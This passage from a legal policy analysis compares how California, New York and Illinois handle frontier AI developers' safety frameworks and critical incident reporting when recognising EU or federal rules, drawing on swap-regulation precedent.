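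That reply works only if state officials can read the promise. Companies send the full EU framework to the AI Office, and the code does not require them to publish even a summary if all their models count as "similarly safe or safer" than models already assessed. California could hardly enforce a framework it had never seen. The case for requiring local publication is therefore stronger than the case for local rules on a framework's contents. A state could accept the EU's more demanding list of contents and still require the developer to publish the framework.

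### The case against separating them

The most direct objection is that safety frameworks include incident response. All three states list it among the ten subjects, so a state that recognises another regime's reporting rule cannot leave all incident matters to that regime.

A safety framework can stay under local rules even if incident reporting does not. The framework describes how a developer finds, investigates and responds to incidents in general, and a report describes a particular incident. OpenAI has one response plan for all AI safety incidents and decides, case by case, which laws require a report. Replacing California's reporting rule with a federal one would change that decision but not the plan.

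Suppose a developer's framework commits it to notifying the state within 24 hours of any critical safety incident, and the state then recognises a federal rule that allows 72 hours. If the developer reported after two days, it would comply with the reporting duty, but the state could fine it for breaking its own framework. The developer can avoid this by amending the framework when it opts for the federal rule, so the risk is a reason to draft carefully, but not to keep the two duties together.

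A more serious objection is that regulators need incident reports to judge the framework. A framework can look thorough until an incident shows that nobody followed it or that its safeguards did not work. Under the European Commission's code, serious incidents and near misses can be grounds for reassessing the framework. If a state enforces the framework but another authority receives the reports, the state may lack its best evidence.

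Losing incident reports would affect New York most, because they are one of the few ways its officials could learn that a framework had failed. New York's law requires no audit and, as Morrison Foerster points out, has no whistleblower protections. Illinois will have auditors, and both California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers.

New York's clause requires copies of the reports, which largely answers this objection. The state form calls for only a short description of the incident, whereas a final report under the EU code explains which safeguards failed or how someone got around them. If New York could accept EU reports for some events and received copies, its officials would know more about how well the safety framework worked than from their own form.

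The objection still applies to California's clause, which does not require a copy. It would also apply in New York if the federal rule barred states from using the reports as evidence, as the Moran bill would.

The last objection is that a firm could combine the lighter requirements of each regime. California makes developers publish their safety framework, while the EU lets them keep much of it private. The EU requires detailed incident reports, while California accepts brief ones up to 15 days later. A developer that published only a summary under EU rules and reported incidents only under California's would face less scrutiny than either legislature intended.

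If a jurisdiction recognised only incident reports made under another regime, a developer could not, on paper, fall below the local standard for either safety frameworks or incident reporting. It would still have to meet the whole of the local framework duty, and the other regime's reporting rule could replace the local one only if it was at least as strict.

In practice, a recognised rule might provide somewhat less protection than the local one. "Substantially equivalent" leaves room for small shortfalls, and the foreign authority may not enforce its rule. A state that recognised a complete foreign regime would face the same two problems, so separating the duties does not cause them. That state would also depend on the foreign authority for the safety framework.

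### Why swaps regulators did the opposite

The CFTC readily accepted foreign rules on risk management but was much more cautious about foreign rules on reporting swap data. The AI clauses of California and New York seem to do the opposite. They recognise other jurisdictions' rules on incident reporting but keep the safety framework, the nearest equivalent to a risk-management programme, under state law.

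Banking supervisors abroad already oversaw risk management at most foreign swap dealers. No federal agency has a comparable role for frontier AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California is their local regulator and has no other local authority to rely on.

Dealers also had more to gain from recognition than AI developers do, because it spared them from running a separate risk-management programme for American customers. An AI developer can't easily run two safety programmes either, but it doesn't have to, because the state laws require it to describe its own programme and it can use the same description in every state.

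A dealer's risk-management programme can work even if nobody outside the firm reads it, but a frontier AI framework is meant to inform the public as well as reduce risk. California's law would lose much of its purpose if the state accepted a confidential framework filed elsewhere.

The CFTC needed access to whole databases of swaps, but for critical safety incidents a copy of the report is usually enough. These incidents should be rare, and an official can read a short account of one without any special system.

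A better comparison is the notices of financial trouble that British dealers copy to the SEC. New York's clause follows the same logic, so it is less of a reversal than it appears. California's clause departs from that precedent because it requires no copies.

### Illinois's cumulative test and California's separate one

Illinois's cumulative test partly addresses the objections. A developer could not use a federal law that covers only reporting to escape the rest of the Act. Unlike California's clause, the test would also require the federal audits to cover incident reporting, so an independent auditor would check whether developers were reporting what they should.

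The test still goes further than the problem requires. A narrower clause could accept a federal law for reporting alone and leave the state's own framework and audit duties intact. The timing is also odd, because Illinois's incident-reporting duty begins in 2027 and its audit duty in 2028. For a year, the state would reject a federal reporting rule for not requiring audits, even though Illinois did not yet require them itself.

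One possible defence of the test is that it encourages better federal legislation, because developers that want relief from the Illinois rules have a reason to support a federal bill that includes audits. The incentive is probably weak, because filing an Illinois incident report costs little and an annual federal audit could cost far more.

California's separate test gives relief only from reporting, so it does not need the extra conditions. It would let the state recognise a good reporting law as soon as one existed. Adding New York's requirement for copies would fix the test's main weakness without making recognition depend on unrelated parts of the federal law.

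Illinois could keep its check on unreported incidents in the same way. Its auditors can already demand all materials reasonably necessary for their work, and the framework they audit must cover incident response. So they could examine a developer's internal incident records even if the developer reported to a federal agency. The legislature would need to state clearly that the audit includes checking whether the developer reported every incident it should have under whichever rule applied.
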